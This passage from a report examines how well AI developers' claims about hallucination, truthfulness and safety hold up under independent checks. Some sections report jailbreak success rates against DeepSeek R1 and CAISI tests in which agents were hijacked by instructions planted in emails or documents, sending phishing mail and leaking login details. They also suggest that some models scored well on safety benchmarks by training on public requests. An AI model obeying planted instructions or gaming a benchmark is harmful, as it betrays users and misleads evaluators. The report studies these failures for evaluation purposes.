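In November 2025, Vectara replaced the 1,000 documents with more than 7,700 articles, which it keeps private. The new set covers ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance, and includes articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a manual describing how an electronic device starts up. The old prompt asked for a concise summary based only on the passage. Vectara's new prompt explicitly forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.

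Most rates went up, but by very different amounts.

| Model | August 2025 | Rebuilt leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9%, 44th | 3.3%, 1st |
| GPT-5 | 1.4%, 13th | Over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4%, 32nd | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8%, 93rd | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3%, 146th | Over 10% |

The August figure for GPT-5 is for its high reasoning setting, and in the new results Vectara doesn't specify GPT-5's setting or the version of R1. Even so, the reversal between GPT-5 and Flash-Lite is too large to be due to chance. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, was among the models close behind the leader.

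Anyone choosing a model for long technical documents would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-5 from the old leaderboard. The original number was probably right for short news stories. Vectara had suggested that the old leaderboard's results were also a good guide to systems that answer questions from search results, but the rebuilt test casts doubt on that.

Several reasoning models did badly, but reasoning may not be the cause. In Vectara's earlier experiments, telling V3 to think step by step lowered its hallucination rate from 3.9% to 1.5%, and giving it R1's written reasoning lowered it to 3.3%. Vectara suspects that R1's training made it too helpful. If other reasoning models have the same tendency, a prompt that forbids outside knowledge would make them look worse, though Vectara hasn't shown that this happened.

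The larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the detector's errors. HHEM's check against human reviewers used short articles and two DeepSeek models. The announcement of the new leaderboard gives no error rate for long or technical articles, where it might well be harder to tell whether a statement is supported.

### A claimed improvement under six controls

Some truthfulness claims concern methods for improving models. One popular group, "decoding-time" methods, changes how a model selects each word without changing its weights. Earlier papers reported that these methods added 10 to 30 points on TruthfulQA, but mostly with older models that started at about 25–33%. Newer open models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already score 61% and 76%, which leaves less room for improvement.

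Sun compared 15 methods, including some prompting techniques, with "greedy" decoding, in which the model picks the most likely word each time. The comparison covered five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and three tests, TruthfulQA, HaluEval QA and TriviaQA. Sun's main example is TRACE-LD, a small add-on that learns to adjust the probability of each possible next word. It appeared to raise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score by 7.5 points under lenient conditions, but the score fell by 2.0 points under strict ones.

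| Control | Why it matters | Result for TRACE-LD |
|---|---|---|
| Train the add-on on a different dataset | It may otherwise memorise test answers | Gain falls from 7.5 points to 1.0 |
| Use more than one judge and prompt | One judge may favour a certain style | +1.0, −3.0 or −21.0, depending on the judge and prompt |
| Compare with simple changes of settings | A free adjustment may work as well | Raising the temperature to 0.3 gains 2.0 |
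| Compare answers of similar length, and exclude refusals | Longer or more cautious answers may look more truthful | +0.5 for similar lengths, −2.2 without refusals |
| Calculate a confidence interval | A small gain may be chance | −2.0 on all 817 questions, interval from −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Repeat the test with different random seeds | Scores vary between identical runs | Variation of about 1.3 points either way |

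The choice of judge had the largest effect. With its default prompt, Llama-3.3-70B gave the ordinary answers 59% and the TRACE-LD answers 60%. Qwen-235B gave the same answers 70% and 49%. Sun didn't have people grade them, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate. Changing the Llama judge's prompt raised the ordinary answers' score from 59% to 83%, a far bigger effect than the method was supposed to have.

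A method can also raise the share of true answers while making the model less useful. As Sun increased the strength of contrastive decoding, which steers a model away from a weaker model's word choices, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93%. But the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%. A developer who published only the share of true answers could present this as a nine-point gain in truthfulness.

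Sun's paper is more convincing about the final result than about the drop from 7.5 points. The text says that training on data containing 27% of TruthfulQA produced the 7.5-point gain, but a table shows a 1.5-point loss at the same overlap. If the table is right, leaked questions didn't inflate the score in that run. The full 817-question test doesn't depend on the 7.5 figure, and its interval rules out a gain that large for this add-on on this model.

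The study doesn't rule out a small gain, because Sun calculated that it could reliably detect only effects of about 4.8 points or more. With the Qwen model, TRACE-LD scored 3.9 points above greedy decoding on TruthfulQA but slightly lower on the other two tests. Sun had to write his own versions of two of the older methods because the original code for one of them didn't work with Llama 3, so their failure is weaker evidence than TRACE-LD's failure.

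Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason before it answers, did better. It raised scores in five of the six combinations of model and test.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

The gain doesn't seem to come from longer answers. When Sun told the Llama model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, it scored 75%, 14 points above greedy decoding, and its answers were less than half as long. A new model tested with reasoning could therefore appear 12 points ahead of an equally truthful rival tested without it.

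The 12-point gain on TruthfulQA may still be an overestimate, because it seems to come from a sample of 200 questions. Self-critique, in which the model reviews and rewrites its first answer, gained 12.5 points on a sample of that size but only 3.1 on all 817 questions.

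## Checking claims about safety

Most published safety figures are harmful-response rates. A tester sends a model a list of harmful requests, and the rate is the share that get an answer a judge grades as harmful. To reproduce the figure, an outsider needs the same requests, the same judge and the same system, including any filters the developer runs around the model. Few claims allow this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies, examined the public evidence on ten leading models, and found no single broad safety test that developers applied consistently. Matched pairs of developer claims and independent checks are therefore scarce, and much of the useful evidence comes from changing one part of a test and measuring how much the score changes.

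### The wording of the judge's instructions

In Sun's truthfulness study, changing one judge's prompt moved a score from 59% to 83%. Safety judges are about as sensitive to their prompts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) collected six models' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests on subjects from chemical weapons to copyright. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded these answers under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific information that would help someone do what the request describes. The versions differed in whether they told the judge to assess an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each combination came in three wordings.

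| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from the wording alone. DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% with a version that began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with one that began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Few readers would expect those two sentences to produce different results, and a developer could have published either figure in good faith.

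The order of the models changed much less. Zhang measured it with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Six models make 15 pairs, so the average τ of 0.89 between the 12 rankings means any two rankings disagreed about fewer than one pair on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every wording, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. Among the models in between, GLM-5 usually did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet but did better under two wordings, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet changed places under one. Claude Sonnet was also the judge, so its own place deserves less trust than the others.

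Stricter wordings raised the rates of most models together, so the ranking changed less than the rates did. A table can therefore support a claim about rank if one judge graded every model under the same instructions, even if nobody can reproduce its percentages. Mixing scores from different judges in one table makes both the ranking and the percentages unreliable.

The experiment doesn't show which wording is right, because nobody graded the answers by hand. The true rate for DeepSeek V3 could be near either end of the range or outside it.

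The uncertainty also varies by subject. On the 100 copyright requests, such as requests for song lyrics, the rate moved by 39.6 points between wordings. It moved by 5.4 points or less in every other category. If these figures pool all six models, copyright could account for up to 10 points of movement in the overall rate, and everything else together for less than 3. People reasonably disagree about how closely an answer may follow a protected text before it counts as harmful. The scores for weapons and hacking are steadier than the overall rate, so they are more useful to readers concerned about those risks.

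Zhang also divided the wordings among three judge models. The average τ fell to 0.74, or about two disagreements in 15 pairs. But each judge had different wordings, so the drop could come from the judges, their instructions, or both.

### Checking judges against people

Human grading can show which way a judge errs, and the direction isn't always the same. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's grades with human ones on 200 answers. The human graders called 112 answers unsafe. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with them on 14 answers, 13 of which it passed and they called unsafe. Its harmful-response rate was therefore 50%, compared with 56% from the human graders.

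*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that store information between tasks, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. It erred in the opposite direction, labeling too many answers unsafe. On 855 answers from agents without stored memories, people labeled 83 unsafe and the judge labeled 114. On the answers that used memories, people labeled 177 unsafe and the judge labeled 287. The judge missed almost none of the unsafe answers, but more than a third of the answers it flagged in the second set were false positives.

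The first of those comparisons also shows why a high agreement rate can be misleading. The judge and the human graders agreed on 95.4% of the answers, yet the judge's harmful-response rate was 13.3%, more than a third higher than the human figure of 9.7%. Most answers were plainly safe, so agreement on those kept the overall agreement rate high despite the judge's errors on the rest. When a judge agrees with people on 95% of a sample, its harmful-response rate for that sample can differ from theirs by up to five percentage points, which is a large error if the human figure is only 10%.

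Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judge models grade the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. The judges were fairly consistent about violence and crime but much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. This is more a disagreement about policy than a mistake, so a better judge model won't settle it.

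### Old requests and new ones

If a public list of harmful requests leaks into training data, a model may learn to refuse the requests on that list but still answer similar ones that weren't in the data.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) provides a way to check safety claims. It updates the requests in AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on risks named in government regulations and company policies. GPT-5.4 models rewrote all the old requests and added some for 21 new kinds of risk. GPT-5.4-mini then graded 14 models' responses to both the old and new requests. A refusal earns 1 point, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0, so a higher score is safer, the opposite of a harmful-response rate. The table gives the English results for the open-weight models, counting Mistral Large as one.

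| Model | Old requests | Place | New requests | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.62 | 3 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 3 | 0.61 | 4 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.49 | 5 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 5 | 0.64 | 2 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 6 | 0.45 | 6 | −0.14 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 7 | 0.20 | 7 | −0.10 |

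The seven open models lost 0.11 on average, and their average loss is still 0.11 without Mistral Large. The seven closed models lost 0.01 on average, and none lost more than 0.05.

Four of the 21 pairs of open models changed order, which gives a τ of 0.62. Llama 3.3 70B rose from fifth to second, mostly because the others fell. The order of the models in second to fourth place is uncertain, because their scores are within 0.03 of each other and the new English sample has only 670 requests, which gives each score a standard error of up to about 0.02. But Kimi K2 clearly lost its lead among open models. It fell from fourth among all 14 models on the old requests, behind only three closed ones, to ninth on the new requests.

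### Why the open models lost more

The simplest explanation is that the new requests are harder. Half of them include a technique meant to weaken refusals, so the new set was not meant to match the old one in difficulty. Requests that were harder for every model would have lowered the closed models' scores too, but harder requests may affect some models more than others. A model with shallow safety training might do well on blunt requests and badly on realistic ones, even if it was trained on neither.

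The new kinds of risk can't explain much, because only 42 of the 670 requests involve them. Even if Kimi K2 had complied with all 42, its average would have fallen by only about 0.05.

Training on the old requests is also plausible. AIR-BENCH 2024 came out in July 2024, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 came out in 2025, so their developers could have trained on it, deliberately or not. Meta released Llama 3 8B three months before the benchmark, so its loss of 0.09 must come from something other than training on those requests. Subtracting that 0.09 from the other models' losses, as with new mathematics problems, leaves 0.10 for Kimi K2 and 0.11 for DeepSeek V3.2.

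This estimate is rough because it comes from a single small model, Llama 3 8B, and the new requests might have been unusually hard or easy for it. Llama 3.3 70B, which came out after the benchmark, showed no drop, so open models can't all have been trained on public requests.

Tests of guard models, which screen requests or answers for other models, point the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested them on 1,300 published prompts and 145 of its own. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91% on the published prompts to 34% on the new ones. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the style of the public sets. The new prompts were less explicit, though, so this comparison too can't separate familiarity from difficulty. A guard model's failures also don't show how a chat model would behave.

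Filters on closed services explain part of the contrast between open and closed models, but probably not most of it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets. According to *AIR-BENCH Live*, the companies' moderation blocked every request before it reached the models. Their scores therefore couldn't have fallen, whatever the models would have answered. Without these two, the average loss for closed models rises from 0.01 to 0.02, still far below the open models' 0.11. The published scores can't rule out that weaker filters might have helped the remaining five a little.

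The grading is also weak because GPT-5.4 models wrote the new requests, one of those models graded the answers, and no second judge checked the grades. A constant bias in the judge would mostly cancel out when comparing results on the old and new requests. But if the style of the new requests made the judge stricter, that could have produced some of the losses.

This evidence doesn't show how much of Kimi K2's old score of 0.81 came from familiarity with published requests, but it does show that the score poorly predicted how the model would handle unpublished ones.

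### What an average leaves out

A model's harmful-response rate can stay about the same when requests are reworded, even if the requests it gets wrong change. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in a standard wording and four others with the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 18.9% of the requests in the standard wording and to no more than 20.0% in any other wording. But the requests it answered harmfully differed between wordings, and it gave a harmful answer to about 28% of the requests in at least one wording.

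Across the five models, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the standard wording but a harmful one in another wording. This doesn't seem to be due to chance, because the team found no new failures when it repeated the standard wording five times on two of the models, with randomness set as low as possible. The judge's ratings also closely matched a human grader's in both Chinese and English.

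The models were also inconsistent on harmless requests. When the team reworded these, 6% to 18% went from an answer to a refusal, so the rewording probably exposed a general inconsistency rather than a weakness specific to safety training. Either way, a safety test that uses one wording per request undercounts the requests that can produce harm.

Running each prompt only a few times undercounts safety failures when a model samples its answers with ordinary randomness. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment with 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B.

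| | 5 answers per prompt | 150 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 |

An outsider who repeated the five-answer test would get almost exactly the same 7.5%. Most people would take that figure to mean that the model refuses all but a certain set of requests, which would be wrong by a factor of two. Google's Gemma 3n E4B had a much lower rate, 0.63% in both runs, but the number of prompts that produced an unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290.

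The average is the better guide to what ordinary users will see. The number of requests that can fail is more informative for dangers where a single bad answer matters, but developers seldom publish it.

### Scores that measure something else

A safety score can be reproducible and still be a poor measure of safety. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) examined six benchmarks in which a model sees a picture and must judge whether a situation is dangerous. In one, the conversation part of MSSBench, the unsafe pictures tended to be larger. A rule that labeled a picture unsafe if either side was longer than 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat it, with 88.4%.

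When the researchers chose a subset in which picture size no longer gave the answer away, the size rule dropped to chance, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 79.5%, both about the same as on the full set. These two models, at least, seem to have used the scene rather than the picture size. But nobody could have known this from the original scores, and a model trained on similar pictures could have learned the shortcut. The other five benchmarks didn't leak their answers through the picture files in this way, although some had other flaws.

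A model may also score higher for refusing where refusal isn't obviously right. Many models scored below 0.10 on AIR-BENCH Live's requests for automated decisions and for advice in regulated industries, and Kimi K2 scored 0.00 on both. These are the two areas where Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges disagree about what a safe answer is. A company that wants its model to explain pensions would take a zero on regulated advice to mean the model does its job, but a regulator might not.

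Tests that report refusals separately avoid some of this confusion. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, described below, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers at similar rates, 9.0% and 10.7%. But o1 refused half the questions, while Claude refused 3.6% and usually gave a safe and relevant answer instead.

### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filters

DeepSeek published an unusual amount about the safety of its R1 model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues call the model's own safety moderate and "comparable with GPT-4o", meaning the May 2024 version. They say a "risk control system" raises it to "a superior standard".

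According to the longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this system checks each conversation on DeepSeek's service against a list of keywords. It sends any match to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, with a set of safety rules, and uses V3's review to decide whether to withdraw the answer. The system is part of the service, not the weights, so someone who downloads R1 doesn't get it, although DeepSeek published V3's instructions and advises others to build something similar.

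DeepSeek tested R1 both with and without its service, so its report shows how much of the safety came from the service. In the table, "jailbreak" means an attempt to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

| Test | R1 alone | R1 with DeepSeek's filters | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | 85.9 | 95.0 | 92.2 |
| HarmBench (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 | 72.7 |
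| In-house questions, unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| In-house questions, refusals | 5.6% | 27.3% | 17.1% |
| In-house questions with jailbreaks, unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% | 30.4% |

On direct questions, the comparison with GPT-4o is fair. With 1,120 in-house questions, chance could account for the difference between 25.2% and 22.0%. When DeepSeek translated the questions into 50 languages, R1 alone scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. But under jailbreaks, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The article's main text warns that jailbreaks can work on R1, but its one-line verdict of "moderate" doesn't convey how often they do, and readers have to find the rate in the detailed safety report.

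*DeepSeek-R1* states that its rivals' results include whatever filters their developers run, so the first column compares R1 without filters to GPT-4o with them. That probably makes R1 look worse than it would in a comparison of models alone, but the comparison is still useful to a company choosing between hosting R1 itself and paying OpenAI for its filtered service.

The same mixture affects outside tests. In early 2025, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. However, a safeguard had rejected 44.8% of the inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The result is a good reason to consider OpenAI's service safer, but it doesn't show how o3-mini would have behaved without the safeguard.

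With its filters on, DeepSeek's service was safe largely because it refused more often. The filters raised R1's refusal rate on ordinary in-house questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, and to 87.3% under jailbreaks.

DeepSeek's explanation for R1's score of 35.0 on HarmBench is incomplete. DeepSeek attributes the score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 HarmBench requests that Zhang used. If DeepSeek used the same 400, R1 failed about 260 of them. Even if it failed every copyright request, it also failed about 160 of the other 300, so copyright can explain less than half of the failures.

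DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 67.0 on HarmBench without filters, a harmful-response rate of 33%. Zhang's independent results for V3 on the same benchmark ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, which includes DeepSeek's figure. This is weak confirmation, because the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible rate. DeepSeek also replaced the benchmark's usual judge, a smaller model it found unreliable, with GPT-4o, and the two groups may have tested different releases of V3.

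For the in-house questions, DeepSeek reports that its judge agreed with people on more than 95% of a sample. A judge can reach that level of agreement and still overstate the harmful-response rate by a third, as the study of agents with memories shows. Errors of that size could explain the difference between R1 and GPT-4o on direct questions, but the difference between 85.9% and 30.4% is far too large for them to explain.

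### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (March 2025), an independent academic study, describes the models as robust against direct harmful requests but vulnerable to jailbreaks, with R1 riskier than V3. DeepSeek's own table shows the same pattern.

NIST announced that in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect the results.

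CAISI's 94% and DeepSeek's 85.9% aren't directly comparable because they come from different versions of R1, different requests and different graders. A response to a jailbreak also isn't necessarily useful. But in both evaluations, R1 without its filters gave way to jailbreaks most of the time. The politics around CAISI's evaluation give little reason to discount this result, since DeepSeek had published a similar figure for its own model.

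DeepSeek's detailed numbers for the model without filtering hold up fairly well. Its summary holds up for direct requests but not for manipulated ones. The claim about a "superior standard" remains largely unchecked because it concerns the filtered service, and CAISI tested the weights. The 4.3% in DeepSeek's table has not been independently confirmed.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which DeepSeek's safety report doesn't cover. An attacker can try to hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the email or documents it reads. NIST reports that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such malicious instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. According to Ticong, the original R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American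 models. A model's refusal rate on harmful questions is a poor measure of this risk, because the user of a hijacked agent hasn't asked for anything harmful.

### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

Open-weight models can have stronger safeguards than R1. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and called its performance on safeguards and security mixed, but the model did better than other Chinese open-weight models in several tests.

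The best result was for resistance to hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective one for each situation, and never managed to hijack GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, with or without a public jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. This result looks very different from R1-0528's 94%, but the requests weren't the same, and 30 requests are too few to distinguish a good model from a very good one. A model that failed none of them could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10%.

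The refusals depended heavily on how a request looked. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten of ExploitBench's attack-building tasks, and the model never refused. The tasks contain no statement of bad intent, and security researchers do similar work for good reasons, so refusing all of them might not be the right policy. But the second result shows that GLM-5.2 would help with attacks, and a developer who published only the first could have given the impression that it wouldn't.

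In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The test measured only whether the model answered and how fully, not whether its answers were correct.

Filters complicate this comparison, as they did DeepSeek's. CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, including any separate filters the developer had set up for particular subjects. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as someone hosting them would run them by default. An unknown part of the gap in biology therefore comes from the filters rather than the models themselves. Added filters don't affect the finding that GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models, because CAISI ran all of them without any.

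Someone who hosts the weights can remove the safeguards that CAISI measured, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no scores for safeguards or hijacking, so there was no company claim for these results to confirm or refute. Government testers don't always supply the missing scores. CAISI's December 2025 page on Kimi K2 Thinking covers ability and political censorship but gives no refusal rates, and the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 measured how well the model could hack but not how often it would refuse to.

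## Estimating how many claims survive

A survival rate is the share of checked claims that pass. Nobody seems to have published one for open model releases in general, so any estimate has to combine checks that different people made for different reasons. Small decisions about what to count can change the result a lot.

### Deciding what counts as survival

Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA-Diamond includes seven scores that developers had published themselves. All seven are within two standard errors of Epoch's results, but only three are within one percentage point, and only DeepSeek R1's is no higher than Epoch's. Someone who chose the criterion for survival after seeing these gaps could report a rate of 100%, 43% or 14%.

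The remedy is to fix the criterion before testing. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, grades each attempt from 0 to 10 against a preset criterion, and "the bar itself is never loosened at grade time". A result that narrowly misses the criterion can earn a 7 as a near-reproduction, but it doesn't count as a success. Few people who test models publicly commit to their criteria in advance. In the database that Reuel and colleagues audited, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though some plans may exist that nobody entered. Committing in advance is feasible, since CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results.

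The criterion also has to cover repeated attempts and failed runs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sorts reproductions into three groups: a match within a set tolerance, a result that doesn't match, and no result. For example, attempts to reproduce a score of 30.26 for Latxa 7B, an open Basque language model, produced results but no match. It's sensible to keep the third group separate, because a check that never ran isn't evidence against the developer. But the study counts a match if at least one attempt succeeds, which is lenient. If each attempt has a 40% chance of landing within the tolerance, five independent attempts will produce at least one match 92% of the time.

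The choice of denominator matters as much. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested ten models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. Only DeepScaleR showed a robust gain across benchmarks. The developers of two of the ten had aimed for shorter answers rather than better ones, so they had no claimed gain to check. Excluding those two makes the rate one in eight rather than one in ten. Three of the remaining eight are versions of Open-RS from one team, so counting by project gives one in six.

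### The checks side by side

The table groups the checks by what had to survive. A blank result means that the evidence doesn't give a rate.

| What must survive | Claim | Number checked | Survives if | Result | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Score on GPQA-Diamond (Epoch AI) | 7 developers' scores | Within two standard errors | 7 of 7 | Careful runs, but few models and one easy test |
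| Number | Scores on 15 common benchmarks (SPAR) | 194 pairs | No pass mark | | Broad, but some settings differ |
| Number | Scores from two or more organisations (Reuel and colleagues) | 181 groups | Within 5% of the scale | 87 of 181 | Weak, since some groups may not include the developer |
| Number | Hallucination or harmful-response rate | Single cases | | | Very few matched pairs |
| Rank | Same order with different software running the weights (*The Silent Hyperparameter*) | 20 combinations | Order unchanged | 19 of 20 | Fair, but not a test of developers' claims |
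| Rank | Lead of one answer near the top of a test (Lin and Lin) | 32 orders | Same order in the other half of the answers | 24 of 32 | Weak, because the comparisons share answers |
| Rank | Order of open models on a safety test (*AIR-BENCH Live*) | 21 pairs of models | Same order on new requests | 17 of 21 | Fair, with a single judge |
| Rank | Trained model beats its starting model (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 8 models | Robust gain across benchmarks | 1 of 8 | Good for small research models, poor for large ones |
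| Rank | First place on a public leaderboard | Single cases | | | Well documented, but chosen because of a dispute |
| Inference | A better average means a better model across tasks (Oh) | 1,702 pairs of models | Passes three robustness tests | About 811 of 1,702 | Broad, but not limited to developers' claims |
| Inference | A named design change caused the improvement (Türkoğlu) | 73 claims | Controlled comparison shows a gain | | Developers ran such a comparison for only 19 |
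| Inference | The model does as well on new or unfamiliar tests | Single cases | | | Mixed results, and the new tests are often harder |

Averaging the rows would be meaningless, because it is much easier for a model to keep its place when the software changes than to keep its lead on new tasks.

Even the perfect result in the first row is weak evidence of a high survival rate. If only 65% of such scores would pass, all seven would still pass about one time in twenty. Larger gaps occur on this test. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings. That model isn't in the comparison, which included only one model per developer.

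The 32 orders in the sixth row come from saved answers to mathematics contests. Lin and Lin took pairs of models that both got at least 95% right in one half of the answers and differed by a single answer. Eight of the 32 orders reversed in the other half. Larger leads are only somewhat more reliable as a guide to other tests. Lin and Lin also predicted which of two closely ranked recent models would do better on one benchmark from their results on eight others. The predictions were right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Artificial Analysis measured all those scores itself, so exaggeration by developers can't explain the wrong predictions.

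The broad order of models is steadier. When models were ranked by developers' own scores, their order on one benchmark had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with a ranking built from other benchmarks. The published scores are therefore consistent with each other, but they could also be consistent if every developer exaggerated by the same amount.

The claims about design changes are mostly untested rather than refuted. Of the 73 that Türkoğlu found, 34 came with no comparison and 20 with a comparison that also changed other things. Only four of the 40 reports in his sample mention more than one training run or give the spread between runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards does. Türkoğlu cites Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the design behind most language models, in one shared implementation. Most didn't help there, so a change isn't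 likely to be useful just because a successful model includes it.

### Looking for a better rate

Lin and Lin's *Balance of Benchmarks* has the most promising data for a better estimate. They matched 824 Artificial Analysis scores to developers' scores for the same models on 13 benchmarks, over four times as many pairs as SPAR has. They used the pairs to study how much weight repeated measurements should get and didn't count how many developers' scores survived, but they have released the developers' scores, so someone else could. The survival rate might come out slightly too high, because they had already dropped scores for which their sources differed by more than five points.

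*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) gives a rate, but for closed models and for results published by software engineering researchers. For one study, 25 of 32 reported values (78%) fell inside the 95% range of 30 new runs. In five other cases, the original value was lower than in any of the new runs, which is not what exaggeration would produce. For another study, 21 reported values fell outside the expected interval, but the trends between them reappeared.

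The "over-claiming" labels that LLM Stats gives some models on coding can't be used to estimate what share of claims survive. The site fits a line through developers' claims and other evidence, then measures how far each model is from the line. Distances above and below a fitted line normally average out to zero, so some models will appear to over-claim even if every developer is honest.

### Which claims get checked

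Nobody draws claims at random for checking, and the ways in which people choose them push the estimates in different directions.

Chandak and colleagues chose their seven reinforcement learning papers for popularity, and each had between 100 and over 3,000 likes on X. Surprising results attract attention and are also more likely to be wrong, so the failures in that group probably make reinforcement learning papers look worse than they are. Checking claims because they look suspicious introduces the same bias. LMArena ranked the public version of Llama 4 Maverick after a dispute over the version that had earned the published score, and a typical release with an unremarkable rank would not have received that attention.

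The seven GPQA-Diamond scores, however, come from large, well-known companies that have staff to run tests and expect outsiders to repeat them. A small team releasing its first model may have neither the staff nor the same incentive to report accurately, so seven out of seven is probably too high a survival rate for small developers' claims.

Matched pairs also exist only where an outsider ran the same test. SPAR's collections contained about 2,500 scores from developers, but only 194 pairs (fewer than 8% of that number) passed its checks. Popular tests tend to be public and easy to run, which makes agreement more likely than on an agentic test or a company's own benchmark. The survival rate for numbers therefore probably overstates the rate for published scores as a whole. The bias runs the other way for inferences. Popular tests are the most likely to have leaked or been targeted in training,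 so checks that start from them will probably find more failed inferences than checks of obscure tests would.

Testers also bias the survival rate. They raise it when they keep looking for faults in their setup until they match the published score, and lower it when they unknowingly use a faulty host.

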